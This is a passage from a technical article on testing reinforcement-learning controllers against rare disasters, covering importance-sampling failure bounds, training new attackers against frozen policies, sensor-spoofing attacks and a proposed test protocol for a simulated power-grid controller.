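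A simpler precaution is to draw some episodes from normal operation. If half of 50,000 samples in the voltage example came from the real distribution, about 34 of them would reveal the low-voltage route. A route with a probability of one in a million would probably still go unseen.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture to get a guaranteed upper limit. If a share α of the samples comes from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With N samples and an accepted error probability β, their limit is the weighted average, plus a term for the spread of the results, plus:

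7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

In their test of a car braking behind another, this limit approached the true failure rate faster than the limit from an ordinary count. For very rare disasters, however, the last term is too large. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.5 it is about 17/N, while ordinary testing that finds no disasters gives a limit of 3/N. By a rough calculation, the weighted limit is better only when ordinary testing would produce at least a hundred failures. The mixture is therefore more useful for finding failures than for certifying that they are extremely rare.

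A developer who knows the attack rate can run far fewer episodes by testing attacked episodes separately. In the κ example, about one episode in a thousand contains an attack. If 3,000 attacked episodes bring no disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate is 0.001 per attacked episode, or one in a million overall. Reaching that overall limit would otherwise take three million episodes. The shortcut assumes that episodes without attacks carry no risk. If attacks are ten times as frequent as assumed, the overall limit is ten times as high.

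### An attacker trained against the finished policy

An attacker used in training has learned the weaknesses of earlier versions of the policy, and the policy has since adapted to that attacker. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For one of five humanoid agents, none of these caused a failure any more, although the agent could still fail.

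The tester should therefore freeze the finished policy π and train new attackers against it. With π fixed, an attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which the tester can solve exactly in a small grid world. Let H(s, a) be the highest probability of an eventual disaster after action a in state s, when the attacker takes over with probability κ at each step. Then:

H(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [(1 − κ) H(s′, π(s′)) + κ max_b H(s′, b)]

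The bracket is 1 if s′ is a disaster and 0 if it is the goal. If all values start at zero, repeated updates converge to the worst-case disaster probability. This calculation would have been easy to add to the 2019 grid-world experiments.

In a large network, the attacker also has to be a learner, and it may fail to find a weakness because it trained badly. The tester can check for this by running the attacker against a policy with a known weakness, such as a Q-learner that walks along the edge of the cliff. The tester can also plot the damage against the attacker's training time to see whether the damage has levelled off.

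A test should include several attackers with different starting points and aims because, according to *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), methods that search for failures tend to converge on a single type. An attacker that minimises return may cause many small losses rather than one blackout, so at least one other should aim only at disasters. After picking the most harmful attacker, the tester should measure its effect on new episodes, because some of its apparent success will have been luck.

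An attack can also be too strong to be informative. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attack there is overwhelming, no policy can succeed, so failure isn't evidence against any particular policy. They also found that a learner trained to plan for a very large set of worst cases avoided the path to the goal. They address this by weakening the attack in each state until a chosen share of the gap between normal and worst-case value remains achievable. In a test, the attack strength should stay fixed, but the tester should report how well the best available controller does under the same attack.

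### False measurements and messages

The κ-operator assumes that the learner acts on the true state whenever it has control. A single false reading at a random step matters little, because at worst it causes one wrong action, which an attacker in control could have chosen anyway. A sensor that stays wrong violates the assumption more seriously, because it can cause wrong actions at many steps.

Suppose a faulty sensor in the cliff world reports the learner's position one column too far to the right. The learner follows the route one row up from the edge. When it is above the last cliff cell, the sensor reports that it is in the goal's column, so the learner moves down twice and falls. This happens on every crossing, although the learner never loses control of a move. Raising κ only shifts the learner to the top row, where it turns down in the same column and falls after three downward moves.

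Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, treat this danger with separate Bellman operators, in which the attacker changes what the policy sees but not the state of the environment. They found that such attacks can increase safety violations without reducing the reward, so anyone monitoring only the reward could miss them. They also derive a limit on the damage and conclude from it that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The κ-operator encourages this too, but the part of the limit that depends on distance is small, at most about 1% of the total when γ = 0.99.

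In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found that controllers trained for safety can violate their limits when an attacker alters their sensor readings. Regularising the policy against altered inputs reduced the damage, but training it against attacks helped inconsistently.

Fan and colleagues recommend reporting violations per step and early endings alongside the total cost. A run with 20 violations in 50 steps has a lower total than one with 30 in 300 steps, but four times as many violations per step. The total can mislead in the same way on a power grid, where a blackout ends the episode.

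Altered messages between agents fall outside the κ-operator for the same reason, since every agent keeps control of its own actions.

### What robustness benchmarks vary

Robustness research usually divides disturbances into those that affect observations, actions and the environment. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues covers all three. For changes to the environment, it tests each policy under 50 random settings and reports the worst result. If 2% of the possible settings are dangerous, there is a 36% chance that the 50 include none of them.

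The study also shows why baselines need equal tuning. In 9 of its 18 tasks, the training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Better settings raised the robustness of ERNIE, a method designed to be robust, by 66% on average.

The study does not include spreading failures. Li and colleagues name two similar benchmarks, RRLS and Robust Gymnasium, but it is unclear whether either includes such failures. A power-grid simulator is the better starting point for a network controller because failures can spread in it.

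### A protocol for a network controller

The following protocol would test a controller trained with the κ-operator on a simulated grid, such as the 14-bus grid in Grid2Op:

1. Before training, define a disaster, for example as the loss of more than 10% of the load, and set the highest acceptable rate. Fix the attack models at the same time: single hostile actions, random line outages, takeovers lasting an hour, simultaneous outages of two lines, outages that become more likely as load rises, and false measurements. Report the last of these separately, since the κ-operator does not claim to cover it.

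2. Train with one value of κ and test with true attack rates from a hundredth to a hundred times that value. The grid-world tests stopped at twenty times the assumed rate, and estimates for a real grid could be further off.

3. Vary how closely failures are linked, from independent outages to lines that always fail together, but keep each line's own failure rate constant. Results at several points in between show how much damage comes from the link itself. Let overloaded lines trip as well, and use more than one tripping rule.

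4. Give every baseline the same failure model and the same tuning effort. Include an ordinary learner trained under simulated attacks, a controller that follows the N-1 rule, and a one-step action filter. Compare the learners after several amounts of training, because the κ-operator's main advantage may be that it needs less experience.

5. Train at least ten policies with each method and freeze them. Then train several new attackers against each policy, and check them on a policy with a known weakness. If anyone changes a policy afterwards, repeat this step.

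6. For each attack model, report the disaster rate and its upper limit separately from the reward. With six attack models, a limit of 4.8/n instead of 3/n for clean tests keeps the chance that any of the six is wrong below 5%. Also report the load lost, the steps survived, and how often the grid returns to normal service.

7. Measure what the robust policy costs when nothing goes wrong, and calculate how frequent attacks must be to justify it. If it earns 2 units less in a normal episode but saves 400 in an attacked one, it pays off once about one episode in 200 contains an attack. The grid's owner can then judge whether attacks are likely to be that frequent.
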